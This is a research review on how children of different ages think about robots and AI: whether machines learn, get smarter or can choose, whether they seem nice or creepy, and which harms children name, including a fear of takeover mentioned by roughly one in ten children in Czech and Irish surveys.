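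Neither percentage shows how common these beliefs are, because the questions were open. The 12 are the pupils who happened to mention built-in knowledge. If the researchers had asked everyone whether AI can learn, more might have said no. Pupils who wrote only that AI is in phones, or that they didn't know how it worked, could have held either belief.

Only 18.4% of the pupils rated their knowledge of the subject 4 or 5 out of 5, and 38.5% rated it 1 or 2. Mertala and Fagerlund conclude that most of the misconceptions are shallow and should be fairly easy to correct. But at least two of the pupils who wrote about installed knowledge were among the confident ones. This idea is easy to be confident about, since people do install software on computers and a child may have watched them do it.

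### How older pupils think machines learn

Interviews can show what a pupil means by "learn". In *Exploring Students' Preinstructional Mental Models of Machine Learning*, Marx, Leonhardt and colleagues (2023) interviewed eight German pupils, most of them in eighth grade, for 43 to 69 minutes each. The pupils tried facial recognition on a phone and then ChatGPT, and explained how they thought each worked.

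Most of them assumed that the system keeps its training data and compares new input with it. On this view, a phone recognises its owner by checking the face in front of it against saved faces, and learning means collecting more examples. Such a machine would recognise more things as it learned, but it might not become any better at reasoning.

One pupil thought that developers had given ChatGPT some grammar rules and a vocabulary by hand, and that it had then searched the internet by itself for new data to enlarge the vocabulary. Another described AI as always learning and striving to improve itself. Someone who believes that AI wants to improve and never stops learning could come to expect it to overtake people.

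In a follow-up study, *Identifying Secondary School Students' Misconceptions about Machine Learning*, Marx, Witt and Leonhardt (2024) interviewed five pupils and identified six misconceptions. One, "Continuous Learning", is again the belief that AI keeps learning all the time while people use it. Others are that users train the model, that it gathers data autonomously, and that it behaves as somebody programmed it to. The last fits poorly with the others, because a machine that only does what its programmers wrote is less able to surprise them.

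The two studies include 13 interviews in total, so they can show that these ideas exist but not how widespread they are. A larger study is more useful for that, although its questions were about reasoning and not directly about learning.

Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2025), in *Children's Mental Models of AI Reasoning*, set up a puzzle booth at a university open day in the United States. The 106 children who took part were in grades three to eight, so roughly eight to fourteen years old. They solved puzzles made of coloured grids, in which the player works out a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new grid. Each child then wrote down whether AI could solve the puzzles and, if so, how. The researchers sorted the answers into three accounts:

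| How AI would solve the puzzle | Share of children | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It finds patterns in data or examples | 36% | "if it gets enough data to train, then it can learn" |
| It applies rules or information that it has been given | 32% | "they are coded to be able to" |
| It is just smart | 32% | "cause they are robots and are very smart" |

Only the children in the first row clearly described learning, and some of them also described improvement. A sixth-grader wrote that AI "gets better over time", and an eighth-grader wrote that it can learn "by trying over and over again". Children who said that AI is just smart explained its success without mentioning learning, but they did not deny that it learns. They often pointed out how fast it is or recalled something hard that they had seen it do.

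The "just smart" answer became less common from grade to grade and did not appear after sixth grade, while answers about patterns and data became more common and were the most frequent by seventh grade. The exact ages may not hold elsewhere, because only 21 of the children were in the top two grades and families who visit a science open day are not typical. Whether children had used chatbots, voice assistants or other kinds of AI made no detectable difference to their answers.

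If the trend is real, it affects how children could arrive at the three-step argument. A nine-year-old who thinks robots are smart because they are robots can skip the first step, that robots learn, and go straight to robots being smarter than people and then to danger. A thirteen-year-old who explains AI by training has a reason to expect it to improve, but also a reason to expect limits, because a machine that learns from data can run short of data.

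Some of the children set other limits on what AI can do. A fourth-grader reasoned that "if the people who program it can, AI can do it too". She meant this as praise, but taken literally it gives no reason to think that AI could do what its programmers cannot. Before the open day, Dangol and colleagues had also asked eight children to design puzzles that would be easy for them but hard for AI. An eight-year-old wrote a riddle that depended on two meanings of "getting out" in baseball, because he thought AI wouldn't get the joke, and a nine-year-old asked how you start a relationship.

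The oldest of the eight, a girl of 14, believed that AI improves but that there are things it cannot do. She said that AI could probably solve harder puzzles if people gave it examples first, and that its abilities depended on how developed it was. Then she drew a zombie, a witch, a unicorn and a ghost and asked which was the odd one out. She said AI would struggle with this puzzle because it needs "human experience that is outside of logical thinking". She may have been wrong about the puzzle, but her two beliefs were consistent, since more examples would not give a machine human experience.

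### Learning and ability in people

Children also have theories about whether learning makes people smarter, and they may apply these to machines. The psychologist Carol Dweck distinguishes an *entity* theory, in which each person has a fixed amount of intelligence and learning only adds knowledge, from an *incremental* theory, in which intelligence itself grows with learning and effort. Someone with an entity theory can agree that a robot learns but deny that it is getting smarter. Someone with an incremental theory would probably think that any robot that learns is also getting smarter.

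Young children often do not distinguish between trying hard, doing well and being clever. In the 1970s John Nicholls showed children films of two pupils who got the same score on the same work, although one tried hard and the other messed about. He asked which was smarter. The youngest children tended to pick the one who tried hard. It was only at around eleven or twelve that many children reasoned that the pupil who messed about must have more ability. These older children thought of ability as a capacity that limits how much a person can achieve through effort.

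This gives some support to how Williams and colleagues interpret their question about learning. If a five-year-old hardly distinguishes learning things from being clever, she may mean something close to "robots can get smarter" when she agrees that robots can learn. That interpretation is less safe for a twelve-year-old, who can think that a machine learns a great deal but that there is a limit to how smart it can get.

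All of this assumes that children reason about machines as they do about classmates, and there is reason to doubt it. Adults and children in the maze study judged a lucky mouse and a lucky robot by opposite standards. A child might believe that her own brain grows when she practises but that a robot can only be as good as its program. None of the robot and AI studies described above tested for both beliefs in the same children, though this would be simple to do.

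### Whether learning would carry machines past people

To conclude that a robot that learns will become smarter than people, a child has to assume that it will keep improving, that nothing will stop it below the human level, and that people will not improve just as quickly. Children have touched on each of these assumptions. The pupil who spoke of perpetual learning expressed the first, while the German children who thought that machines have built-in limits disagreed with the second. But no study appears to have asked children directly whether learning will make machines smarter than people, so adults have largely inferred this belief from children's answers to other questions.

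Surveys of teenagers have asked related questions, but not whether robots can learn or whether learning makes them smarter. Pew Research Center (2026) questioned 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025. It first told them that AI "is designed to learn tasks that humans typically do", so it could hardly have measured whether they already thought AI learns. It then asked whether AI "today" would do better or worse than people in six jobs. For teaching a skill, 34% said AI would do better and 26% said worse, but for making a hiring decision, only 15% said better and 47% said worse.

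Pew asked teenagers how AI would affect society over the next 20 years, not whether it would become more capable. A teenager could expect an enormous effect even if AI never gets smarter, as long as enough people use it. Those who expected a good effect gave their main reason in their own words, and Pew classed only 4% of these reasons as about AI being more accurate or smarter. The others may still have expected AI to get smarter, since "it makes life easier" is a more natural answer to why AI would be good for society.

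*When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) put a more direct question to adults. It asked members of the Swedish public whether AI development will lead to computers or robots that can do all types of jobs as well as humans, and if so when. It also asked whether AI will lead to superintelligent machines "that become impossible for humans to control", with superintelligence meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. Someone who expects superintelligent machines that people can control has to answer no to this question. A version for children would need to ask separately whether robots will become smarter than people and whether they will become dangerous.

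The PopBots lesson plan contains the closest match to the missing question. After the children, aged four to six, had played rock-paper-scissors, the researcher was to point out that the robot gets better with practice and ask whether it could get smarter than them at the game. The researcher would then ask children who said yes whether having taught the robot all the rules meant that they were still smarter. These questions were prompts for class discussion, not part of the before-and-after questionnaire, and they concerned only one game.

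## Why a smart robot might seem kind, strange or threatening

People depend on surgeons and pilots who know far more than they do, and usually feel safer because of that knowledge. To get from "smarter" to "dangerous" in the three-step argument, a child must also assume something about how the robot will use its intelligence.

The argument leaves out two conditions. The robot has to be able to choose, since a machine that can only follow its makers' instructions can't turn against them. Such a machine might still hurt someone, but because of a fault or a person's order rather than its own choice. The robot also has to want something bad, or pursue some other goal without caring what happens to people. Psychologists have asked children about both conditions, though usually to learn how children understand minds and free will rather than whether they think robots are dangerous.

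### Whether a robot can choose

Children's ideas about choice are still changing at the ages when researchers ask them about robots. *Children's Developing Beliefs About Agency and Free Will* (Flanagan and Kushnir, 2022) reviews experiments in which four-year-olds said that people cannot choose to fly and also cannot choose to resist a tempting food. By six or seven, children generally think that a person can consider alternatives and act against a desire. A four-year-old who says that a robot "had to" do something might therefore say the same about a person.

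*Do Children Ascribe the Ability to Choose to Humanoid Robots?* (Flanagan, Rottman and Howard, 2019) compared a robot with a person directly. Thirty-two children aged five to seven watched videos of either Robovie, a toy robot about 35 centimetres tall, or a boy called Billy. Robovie had a program for playing science games, and Billy, whose parents were scientists, played them too. The children heard that neither ever played anything else. They then predicted whether the one they had watched would pick a science game or a history game in three situations.

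When nothing prevented it, the great majority of children expected Robovie and Billy to play the science game. When the science game was broken, most expected both to play the history game instead. When playing the science game would hurt a playmate's feelings, children expected Billy to switch but split about evenly on whether Robovie would.

When the experimenter asked whether Robovie "chose to" or "had to" play the game they had predicted, most of the children said that it had to, and they said the same about Billy. The researchers suggest that children who expected Robovie to give up the broken game may have thought it could choose, but children can expect a robot to adapt without thinking it is free.

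The playmate story is more relevant to danger. Children who expected Robovie to carry on may have thought that it did not care about the other child's feelings, or that it could not recognise them as a reason to stop. Either way, they were imagining a robot that keeps playing while somebody gets upset, without wanting to upset anyone. Adults also took part in a version of the experiment published as *Constrained Choice* (2021). They expected the boy, but not the robot, to respond to his playmate's tears. Unlike the children, they did not expect the robot to stop playing even when the game was broken.

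### Harm by accident

In *The minds of machines*, Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir (2023) interviewed 127 children aged 4 to 11 about Alexa and the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner, which many of the children knew from home, and Nao, a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall that few of them had seen before. They asked about harm that had already happened. In one story, Roomba or Nao hurt someone's toe while moving about. In another, Alexa or Nao said something that made a person cry. The children said whether the machine had done this on purpose or by accident, and whether it had to do it or could have chosen not to.

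| What happened | "On purpose" | "Could have chosen not to" |
|---|---|---|
| Roomba hurt someone's toe | 3% | 74% |
| Nao hurt someone's toe | 7% | 82% |
| Alexa made someone cry | 24% | 79% |
| Nao made someone cry | 19% | 84% |

Most children therefore accepted the first of the missing conditions but denied that the machine meant harm. Roughly seven in ten or more must have said both that Roomba hurt the toe by accident and that it could have chosen not to. These answers fit together if the children saw the machine as clumsy or careless, like a child who runs indoors and knocks over a vase. More of them thought Alexa did harm deliberately, perhaps because it is harder to say something hurtful by accident than to roll over a foot.

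However, the phrase "on purpose" is hard to interpret because, as Flanagan and colleagues point out, it can mean "by design" when applied to a machine. An older child who doesn't think Roomba has intentions may still say it hurt the toe by accident, meaning that nobody builds vacuum cleaners to hurt toes. A younger child may give the same answer but mean that Roomba is nice and would never want to hurt anybody.

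The children also answered questions about a harmless action, such as Roomba cleaning the bedroom because someone had programmed it to clean only that room. Only 54% to 58%, depending on the machine, said it could have chosen to do something else. Children may have thought less about the program when they judged the harmful actions, because those stories described the machine doing its usual job, while the harmless story stressed the program. They may also have felt that anyone who hurts a person should have been able to avoid it.

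Older children were less likely to say that the machine could have avoided the harm. With each year of age, the odds of this answer fell by about a quarter for the hurt toe and by more than a third for the tears. Children up to the age of nine gave it more often than chance would predict, but the ten- and eleven-year-olds did not. With only 15 to 19 children at each age, the study could have missed a modest majority among the oldest. One seven-year-old already reasoned like the older children, explaining that people send Roomba to clean rooms, "but basically it has to move no matter what".

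As children grow up, they come to think that people have more freedom to choose and machines have less. Flanagan and Kushnir think that children probably learn about programs and come to see them as a limit on what a machine can do. There is still little evidence for this. In the Alexa and Roomba study, sixteen children who seemed confused by the word "programmed" or asked what it meant were told that someone had made the machine do something. They were more likely than the other children to say that the machine could disobey its program. But children who had used more kinds of technology did not answer differently, although the researchers knew only which kinds they had used, not how often or for what.

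The younger children's answers need not conflict with those of the PopBots children, hardly any of whom disagreed, before their lessons, that robots always follow the rules. A five-year-old can think that a robot always behaves and also that it could misbehave if it wanted to, just as she might think about a very good classmate.

Children who credited a machine with more mental abilities, such as thinking and knowing good from bad, were somewhat more likely to say that it could have chosen not to cause harm. This slightly supports the idea that children who think a robot is clever will also think it can choose freely. However, none of these questions were about how smart the machine was, and knowing good from bad would be a reason to expect better behaviour from it.

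### Thinking without feeling

Fictional robots that do not care about people often reason brilliantly but have no feelings. In *The Minds That Matter*, Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025) came close to testing how children would judge such a robot. In three studies with 287 American children aged six to nine, they showed pictures of Nao robots that differed only in colour and described each robot as having a different kind of mind. One could figure things out, remember, talk and make choices. Another could feel happy, sad or loving, and knew what was nice and what was mean. A third could feel hunger, pain and tiredness, and a fourth had none of these abilities.

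The second study, with 96 children, was the most careful. Its descriptions also covered what each robot could not do, so children heard that the thinking robot "cannot feel things in its heart". The experimenter checked that they had understood before asking them to rate each robot from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("a lot"). The average ratings were:

| Robot | How smart | How nice | Want to learn from it | Want to be friends |
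|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks | 2.28 | 1.94 | 2.02 | 2.03 |
| Has emotions | 1.51 | 2.45 | 1.62 | 1.98 |
| Has bodily sensations | 1.34 | 2.02 | 1.51 | 1.75 |
| None of these | 0.79 | 1.56 | 0.99 | 1.27 |

Judging by their ratings, the children liked a robot more when it could think and make choices, even if it could not feel. They considered this robot the smartest and the best to learn from, and they wanted to be friends with it as much as with the robot that had emotions. They rated it about half a point less nice than the robot with emotions, but nicer than the one with no mind.

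Six-year-olds' niceness ratings for the thinking robot and the emotional robot did not reliably differ. From seven, children rated the emotional robot nicer, and the gap widened because the thinking robot's rating fell with age while the emotional robot's hardly changed. By then they also rated the thinking robot the smartest of the four. These children were starting to treat smartness and niceness as separate qualities, which a child must do before imagining a robot that is very smart but not at all nice.

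A comparison with the first study suggests that children may find a robot less nice when they are told it has no feelings. The 95 children in the first study heard only what the robots could do, and they rated the thinking robot 2.32 for niceness. Children in the second study, who were told that it had no feelings, rated it 1.94. This drop was bigger than for either of the other robots with minds, but the comparison is only suggestive because the two studies involved different children.

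The word "nice" may have influenced the ratings too, since it appeared in the description of the emotional robot. Grigoreva, Crean and Tasimi found that the ratings didn't depend on how soon after the description they asked about niceness, which is some reassurance. Their scale is a more serious problem for the question of danger, because it ran from "not at all" nice to very nice. A child who thought the thinking robot was cruel could only give it a zero, the same score as a robot she thought was merely dull.

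In the third study, the children had to act on their opinions. Half of them heard two robots give different names to an unfamiliar object and chose which to believe. Children aged about seven and a half or older chose the thinking robot over the emotional one more often than chance. The other half heard that each robot had given some of its stickers, toys or cookies to children who had none, and decided whose example to follow. They showed no preference, but they did not know how much either robot had given, so they had little basis for choosing.

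### Whether clever people seem nice

Research on how children judge people suggests that younger children, at least, tend to expect clever people to be nice. If they expect a smart robot to be nasty, then, they are probably not just extending their view of clever people. Psychologists call it a *halo effect* when someone who notices one good quality in a person assumes others. Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi cite several studies in which children's favourable assumptions about a person's knowledge and character went together.

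Children may assume that a nice person is also knowledgeable. According to the British Psychological Society, Landrum, Mills and Johnston (2013) found that young children sometimes trusted a nice man over a better-qualified nasty one. The children may have taken kindness as a sign of competence, or they may just have liked the nice man more. The researchers worried that this could lead children to believe a friendly manipulator. Children might make the same mistake with a robot that has a friendly face and a pleasant voice.

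Children do not always link being smart with being nice. In an experiment described in *When Helping Hurts*, children watched videos of two groups, one of which received help from an expert. They tended to judge the group that received help less smart, but no less nice. If the halo effect were strong, they should have judged that group less nice as well.

So there is little here to make a child suspicious of intelligence. A child influenced by the halo effect will expect a smarter robot to be nicer, and a child who keeps the two qualities apart can't infer a robot's motives from its intelligence. The idea that a smart robot is nasty has to come from something else, perhaps the way the robot looks.

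### When a humanlike robot becomes creepy

Many adults like robots better when they look more human, but find them creepy when they look almost human. This sudden drop in liking is called the *uncanny valley*. Some scientists think the reaction evolved to help people avoid disease, because an almost-human face looks diseased. If so, small children should have it too. Others think people learn it as they come to expect machines not to have minds.

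In *Creepiness Creeps In* (2019), Brink, Gray and Wellman tested this with 240 people aged 3 to 18, most of them visitors to a natural history museum in Michigan. Each watched a 16-second video of a robot called Kaspar moving its head. Some saw its very humanlike face from the front. Others saw it from behind, with wires and electrical parts visible but no sign of a face. They were then asked whether the robot was "nice or creepy" and whether it made them feel "weird or happy". As a baseline, the researchers also showed a video of Nao, which children of all ages found less creepy than either view of Kaspar.

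Younger children found the face and the wires about equally creepy. From about nine, participants found the face creepier, and the difference kept growing up to at least 16. The younger children probably did understand the words. Of 20 three-year-olds shown an ordinary toy and a disturbing one, 95% correctly picked out the creepy toy, and 85% the one that would make them feel weird.

Age nine may not be a firm boundary. *The uncanny valley effect in typically developing children* reports that typically developing children showed an uncanny valley when choosing between pictures of faces that varied in realism, but autistic children did not. The study used still images of faces rather than videos of a robot, and the effect may depend on what children look at.

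The participants in Michigan also answered questions about Kaspar's mind, such as whether it thought for itself, chose to move, or would feel pain. Among the youngest, those who credited the robot with more of a mind found it less creepy. This link was fairly strong at age four (a coefficient of −0.55, where 0 means no link), weaker at nine (−0.23), and no longer statistically significant from age ten. By 16, those who credited the robot with more of a mind found it creepier, but there were too few older teenagers to tell whether this was more than chance.

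In *Hi, Robot*, an article for the American broadcaster NPR, Wellman and Brink describe young children's attitude as "the more mind the better". They also write that more mind made robots creepier for older children, which goes further than their data. Brink and colleagues show that children stop finding a robot's mind reassuring by about age ten. Based on studies of adults, it is reasonable to guess that a mind then becomes a reason for unease.

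If the guess is right, children of different ages could react in opposite ways to the first steps of the three-step argument. A four-year-old who hears that robots will learn to think for themselves may be pleased, because a thinking robot is more like the people she knows, while a teenager may be disturbed, because she has learned that machines are not supposed to think.

Even in adults, though, the unease seems to have more to do with feelings than with intelligence. Brink and colleagues cite research in which robots unnerved adults more when they seemed to have human feelings. In *The Minds That Matter*, however, six- to nine-year-olds rated the robot with emotions nicest. Making a robot smarter without giving it feelings might therefore not make it much creepier at any age.

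The finding about minds is also only a correlation. Brink and colleagues randomly assigned participants to see Kaspar's face or its wires, but they did not control who believed that it could think. A young child may imagine that a robot has thoughts because she likes it, as she might with a favourite teddy bear. Severson and Carlson (2010) ask whether people who imagine that a robot has experiences believe it does or are only pretending.

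The data are also from 2015 and 2016, so the three-year-olds in the sample are now teenagers. Wellman and Brink suggest that children who grow up with humanoid robots may never find them creepy.

### Being uneasy and expecting harm

A child who calls a robot creepy may not expect it to hurt anyone. She can find a china doll creepy while knowing that it can't move. She can also expect harm from something that doesn't make her uneasy, such as a friendly toy that records what she says. Brink and colleagues did not ask whether Kaspar was dangerous, and a 16-second video of a turning head gave little sign that it was dangerous, or even clever.

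The Sector's *What scares children when it comes to tech?* reports that the researcher Jason Yip often heard children reject a technology by calling it creepy, but they had trouble explaining why, so his team had to design activities to help them work it out. Earlier research with adults had linked creepiness to ambiguous threats. *Introducing and Testing the Creepiness of Situation Scale (CRoSS)* describes a similar theory, that people find others creepy when they can't predict their behavior.

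This would explain why someone might be uneasy about a clever robot without expecting it to do anything in particular. *Hi, Robot* mentions a story by Isaac Asimov in which a small girl adores her robot nanny, but her mother wants it gone because "no one knows what it may be thinking". The mother objects to leaving her daughter with something whose thoughts she can't guess, though she doesn't claim that it plans to hurt the girl. Learning that the robot was even cleverer would hardly reassure her.

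Children seem mostly at ease with chatbots, which have no face that could look uncanny. In *Children's Mental Models of Generative Visual and Text Based AI Models* (2024), Kosoy, Jeong and colleagues asked 18 children aged 5 to 12 at museums in the San Francisco Bay Area about AI, then let them try ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E. Fifteen called AI friendly rather than scary, and nine said it could think for itself. At least six must have said both, so believing that AI could think did not always make it frightening to these children.

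In a second study, Kosoy and colleagues asked 15 children about AI before and after they used it. The share who called it friendly rose from 67% to 85%, though not everyone answered the second time. On a scale from 1 to 3, the average rating for how scary AI was fell from 2.1 to 1.6. The study had no comparison group, and a pleasant session making funny pictures with an adult would probably make most things less scary. Still, if children's unease comes partly from not knowing what a machine will do, trying it out should reduce that unease, though it would not necessarily change what they expect from much more powerful future machines.

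Some of the children used their turns to ask ChatGPT about its motives, which they could not infer from its cleverness alone. A six-year-old asked whether it was nice. An eight-year-old asked whether it was lying, and a child of the same age asked whether it was "just doing this so the government will pay you $10,000". An answer that it wasn't lying would not settle the question, because a lying chatbot could say the same.

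### The same robot at five and at eleven

Suppose a school buys a robot tutor with a lifelike rubber face. The robot answers every question the pupils ask and rolls from desk to desk by itself. One morning it runs over a girl's foot. A five-year-old and an eleven-year-old see it happen, and both think the robot is very smart.

The five-year-old thinks the robot has thoughts, and she likes it more because of them. She says it could have gone round the girl's foot but didn't mean to hurt her, and is probably sorry. The eleven-year-old has never liked the robot's face. He says its program made it go that way, and it can't be sorry because it is a machine. If a researcher asked only whether the robot was creepy, the eleven-year-old would seem to be the one who believed in dangerous robots.

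But each child lacks a belief that the argument depends on. The five-year-old believes that the robot can choose, so she lacks only a reason to think it might want to hurt people. The eleven-year-old is more uneasy, but he doesn't believe that it can disobey, so he can't easily imagine it turning against the school. He could still worry that a robot would keep following its program even with someone in the way, because it could not choose to stop.

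## What harms children fear, and where the idea of takeover comes from

Some children say that robots will turn against people but don't explain how they could. A ten-year-old Irish girl described AI as "robots taking over the world". This is a fear of *takeover*, in which AI systems gain control over people against their will.

Two surveys from 2024, one Czech and one Irish, let children name harms in their own words. About one in ten mentioned takeover, and more mentioned people using AI to hack, cheat or deceive. When the Czech researchers asked whether AI could be dangerous, three quarters of the children said yes, but only an answer in a child's own words shows that the child already had the idea.

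### Three quarters, or one in ten

*Artificial Intelligence in the Everyday Life of Younger School-Age Children*, by Lazarová and Zikl, reports an online survey of 2,209 Czech fifth-graders aged 9 to 12, completed during computing lessons in May 2024. When asked "Do you think AI could be dangerous?", 76.3% answered yes and 23.7% answered no.

Pupils can say that something "could" be dangerous, such as a bicycle, without being very worried about it. Almost none of them answered "I don't know", which Lazarová and Zikl take as a sign that they had clear-cut views. But 21.6% of the same pupils chose "I don't know" when asked whether AI can make mistakes, which is surely an easier question. Perhaps the question about danger offered only yes and no. If so, undecided pupils had to choose one, and the mention of danger may have led them to say yes.

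The 1,685 pupils who said yes then explained in their own words why AI could be dangerous. Of these, 600 gave a vague reason, such as "robot" or "because it's dangerous", and another 194 said they didn't know, so nearly half did not name a particular danger. Takeover was the reason 216 pupils gave, which is 12.8% of those who said yes and just under 10% of the whole sample.

That may be an undercount. A pupil who wrote only "robot" might have been picturing a robot army, or a robot that falls on someone. Lazarová and Zikl also seem to have counted each pupil under one main reason, so a pupil who wrote about both hackers and takeover would be counted under only one of them.

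Hardly any pupils wrote that AI is dangerous because it is too smart, though the three-step argument would lead one to expect that answer. Lazarová and Zikl put "too smart" in a leftover category that contained only 16 answers of all kinds, less than 1% of the total. Some of the 216 pupils who wrote about takeover may have assumed that AI would first become cleverer than people, but if so, they didn't write that down.

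Among the children who said yes, boys mentioned takeover about twice as often as girls (17.8% against 8.1%). Boys mentioned misuse by people about as often as takeover (18.0%). Girls were more likely than boys to mention privacy, identity or surveillance (15.3% against 8.4%), and they more often gave vague answers.

### What Irish children call "not so good"

McLoughlin and McMullen (2024), in *Exploring AI (Artificial Intelligence) with Children & Young People*, describe a consultation by the children's charity Barnardos in Ireland, which surveyed 470 children and, in May and June 2024, held seven focus groups with 65 children aged 10 to 15. McLoughlin and McMullen asked what was good about AI and what was "not so good", and counted how often each theme came up in the answers.

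Takeover came second, with 61 mentions, so at most 61 children, or about one in eight of those surveyed, brought it up. A 13-year-old boy wrote that if AI ever became sentient "it would most likely mean our demise". An 11-year-old girl said that AI could destroy the world.

The Irish and Czech results are surprisingly similar once the vague answers are left out:

| Harm | Share of Czech pupils' specific reasons | Share of Irish children's mentions |
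|---|---|---|
| Misuse by people | 29% | 36% |
| Takeover | 24% | 24% |
| Privacy | 23% | 16% |
| Mistakes and false information | 6% | 14% |
| Job losses | 3% | 10% |
| Other | 16% | not reported |

The match on takeover is partly luck, because the Czech figures are counts of pupils and the Irish ones are counts of mentions. The order of the first three harms is more informative, since two research teams found it independently in different countries. Irish children may have mentioned jobs more often because some of them were older. But a ten-year-old boy also worried about work, saying that if AI did all our jobs there would be no reason to get up "and you won't get enough exercise".

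Barnardos runs workshops on online safety and recruited the children through schools it had been in contact with during the year. Many of the worries about misuse were about scams, predators and people pretending to be someone else online, which are natural topics for such workshops. Children at other schools might have mentioned these worries less.

Both surveys asked children to think of something bad, so a child with no real worries may have named the first bad thing she had heard of. The Irish children sounded more cheerful when they described AI in their own words. "Help", "information" and "answers" came up 111 times, and words like "scary", "creepy" and "bad" 62 times. When they chose from a list of feelings about "AI technology, robots and smart computers", 34% picked "super cool", 26% were not sure, 20% picked "just machines", 17% found them "a bit scary" and 3% didn't like them.

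That 17% can't be compared directly with the Czech 76.3%, because finding something a bit scary is different from agreeing that it could be dangerous. Lazarová and Zikl think that Czech children are more worried than children abroad, and in 2025 they began holding focus groups partly to find out why. But unless researchers ask children in several countries the same question, they can't tell how much of the gap comes from the wording.

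### Liking AI and still seeing dangers

Children who like AI can often also name its dangers. Lazarová and Zikl compare their results with a case study of 60 Swedish pupils aged 11 and 12 who took lessons on AI. The pupils answered five written questions in spring 2023, before the lessons began. When asked for their negative thoughts about AI, all 60 gave at least one. They mentioned that people could use AI badly or become lazy, and that it could make mistakes. Yet 75% described themselves as mostly positive about AI, and 12% as mostly negative.

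After ten lessons, twelve of these pupils took part in group interviews, where they talked more about risks than benefits. They now also mentioned spying, lost jobs, and robots that might turn mean or kill. One of the two groups was still positive overall, while the other was more scared. It is unclear why the darker fears appeared, because the pupils had taken lessons since giving their written answers, only a fifth of them were interviewed, and those interviewed could have picked up ideas from each other.

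The younger American children whom Kosoy and colleagues questioned at museums also had a good opinion of AI. In the first study, the children mostly called it friendly, and 12 of the 18 said it made them feel happy rather than weird. On average, they rated how scary it was at 1.4, on a scale from 1 ("a little bit") to 3 ("a lot"). The scale had no "not at all", so a child who wasn't scared would still have had to choose 1.

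These children chose between pairs of words and had no chance to say what harm they expected. A child could choose "friendly" and still think that AI might do harm. When the children were free to ask ChatGPT anything, one eight-year-old dictated to the researcher, "Is AI going to take over the world?" This mention of takeover was almost unprompted, although the researcher had recently asked the child whether AI was friendly or scary. The question shows only that the child had come across the idea and wanted to know whether it was true.

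### Homework, trouble and starvation

Many children's worries about AI do not involve it turning against anyone. For *If anybody finds out you are in BIG TROUBLE*, Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2025) worked with 37 fifth-graders, aged nine and ten, at one American school in April and May 2024. Only about a quarter had used a chatbot before. In the first of three lessons, the children watched a demonstration of ChatGPT, then wrote and drew how such a tool could help in their daily lives. In the second, they tried six AI helpers, for cooking, homework, sports, games, songwriting and theatre, and filled in worksheets about when a person's judgement would be better.

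The children feared for their own education. They thought that a pupil who let AI do her homework would get no practice, fail her tests and fall behind. They expected teachers to notice if a pupil got high marks for homework but low marks on tests, and one child thought the pupil might be expelled. Finn predicted that you would fail your tests, not get into high school and never find a job, and that "you will die of starvation because you did not graduate".

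That prediction of death from AI has several steps, but none involves a robot that wants anything. Some children worried about their own intelligence. Sophie thought that people who rely on AI "get dumb" from lack of practice. If people became less clever while AI stayed as it is now, machines could still end up smarter than people, although none of the children drew that conclusion.

A child could be both hopeful and worried about the same use of AI. In the first lesson, Ava wanted an AI helper to do her homework so she would have time for films and hobbies. In the second, she warned that homework done by AI would have no mistakes but would give you no practice.

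Dangol and colleagues report no fear of takeover. The children had little reason to mention it, because the lessons were about everyday help and the worksheet questions were about when human judgement was preferable. In the third lesson, though, the children made up their own standards for judging the AI helpers. They wanted accuracy, speed, clear explanations, creativity and friendliness. The researchers note that these standards did not stress keeping people in control. Children who were seriously worried about AI taking over might have wanted to know whether they could stop it.

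### What teenagers write when nobody asks

Teenagers discuss AI on the website Reddit without researchers choosing the subject. Zhu (2026), in *AI Is Turning Too Human*, analysed 11,083 posts about AI from a Reddit forum for teenagers, written between January 2023 and July 2026. AI models developed eight themes from a sample of 600 posts, researchers reviewed the themes, and AI models then sorted the posts into them. The most common theme was everyday and social use, with 36.8% of posts, followed by creativity and schoolwork, and none of the eight themes was takeover.

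The teenagers also raised other harms. One said a teacher had put their photograph into an AI image generator without permission and planned to display the result. The pupil objected but felt powerless because of the teacher's authority. Another wanted to stop their parents from sharing family photos and personal problems with AI systems. The words that stood out in posts about the future concerned jobs, people being replaced, and AI's water use. These posts made up a growing share of the discussion, as did posts about control and safety.

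Some teenagers may have written about takeover even though it was not one of the eight themes. The AI models had to assign every post to one of those themes or set it aside as unclear, so a post about robots ruling the world could have been counted under jobs and human roles, or under personification, where one teenager asked whether chatbots were "gaining consciousness". Zhu also could not check the users' ages. The study does suggest that takeover was not a main topic when these teenagers discussed AI, which they did not do very often. Only about 1% of the forum's posts in the first seven months of 2026 matched the search for AI-related words, up from 0.4% in the three years before.

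Children meet AI mostly at school and on their phones, so their concerns about photographs and schoolwork are to be expected. According to a 2026 Common Sense Media survey cited by Zhu, 86% of Americans aged 9 to 17 had used or interacted with some form of AI, and nearly a quarter did so daily. These figures measure use, not fear, but they help explain why children have so many practical complaints.

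### Whether a robot may walk the dog

Asking children about "AI" in general also hides how much their opinions depend on what the machine is supposed to do. *Don't let the robots walk our dogs* (Rubegni, Malinverni and Yip, 2022) presented ten fictional scenarios to 60 children aged 8 to 14 to learn their hopes and fears about social robots, which are built to talk or interact with people. According to the paper's full title, robots may do homework but not walk dogs.

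The researchers grouped the children's views under four themes: agency (the capacity to choose and act on one's own), comprehension, social and emotional features, and the robot's physical nature. They found that what children accepted and what they rejected was complex and often paradoxical.

Trusting a robot with homework but not with a dog may be less paradoxical than it looks. Many children would happily hand over homework because it is a chore, whereas walking a dog can be fun, and the dog might run off or get hurt. A child who would not trust a robot with her dog may doubt that it would understand what the dog wants or could hold the lead, without thinking that it has bad intentions. The fifth-graders in the American lessons worried more about homework, but they had been thinking about teachers and tests.

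Agency is the theme closest to takeover, but it also includes robots that act on their own without taking over, such as one that wanders off with the dog. The scenarios help identify the kinds of reasons children give, but they can't show which dangers children would have thought of by themselves, because the researchers chose the situations.

The same team then studied the robot's shape. In *It's kind of weird talking to a sphere*, Collyer-Hoar, Rubegni and colleagues (2024) asked 36 children aged nine to eleven about fictional robots that resembled people, animals or machines, in various situations. The children's hopes and fears again fell into four themes, this time called autonomy, cognition, socio-emotional and physical. As the title suggests, a robot doesn't have to look almost human to seem strange, and a child can find a talking ball awkward without imagining that it will rule anyone.

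### Films and videos

Children can learn from their own experience that a chatbot makes mistakes, or that a teacher can misuse a photograph. But AI has never taken over the world, so children must get the idea of a takeover from other people or from stories, or work it out for themselves.

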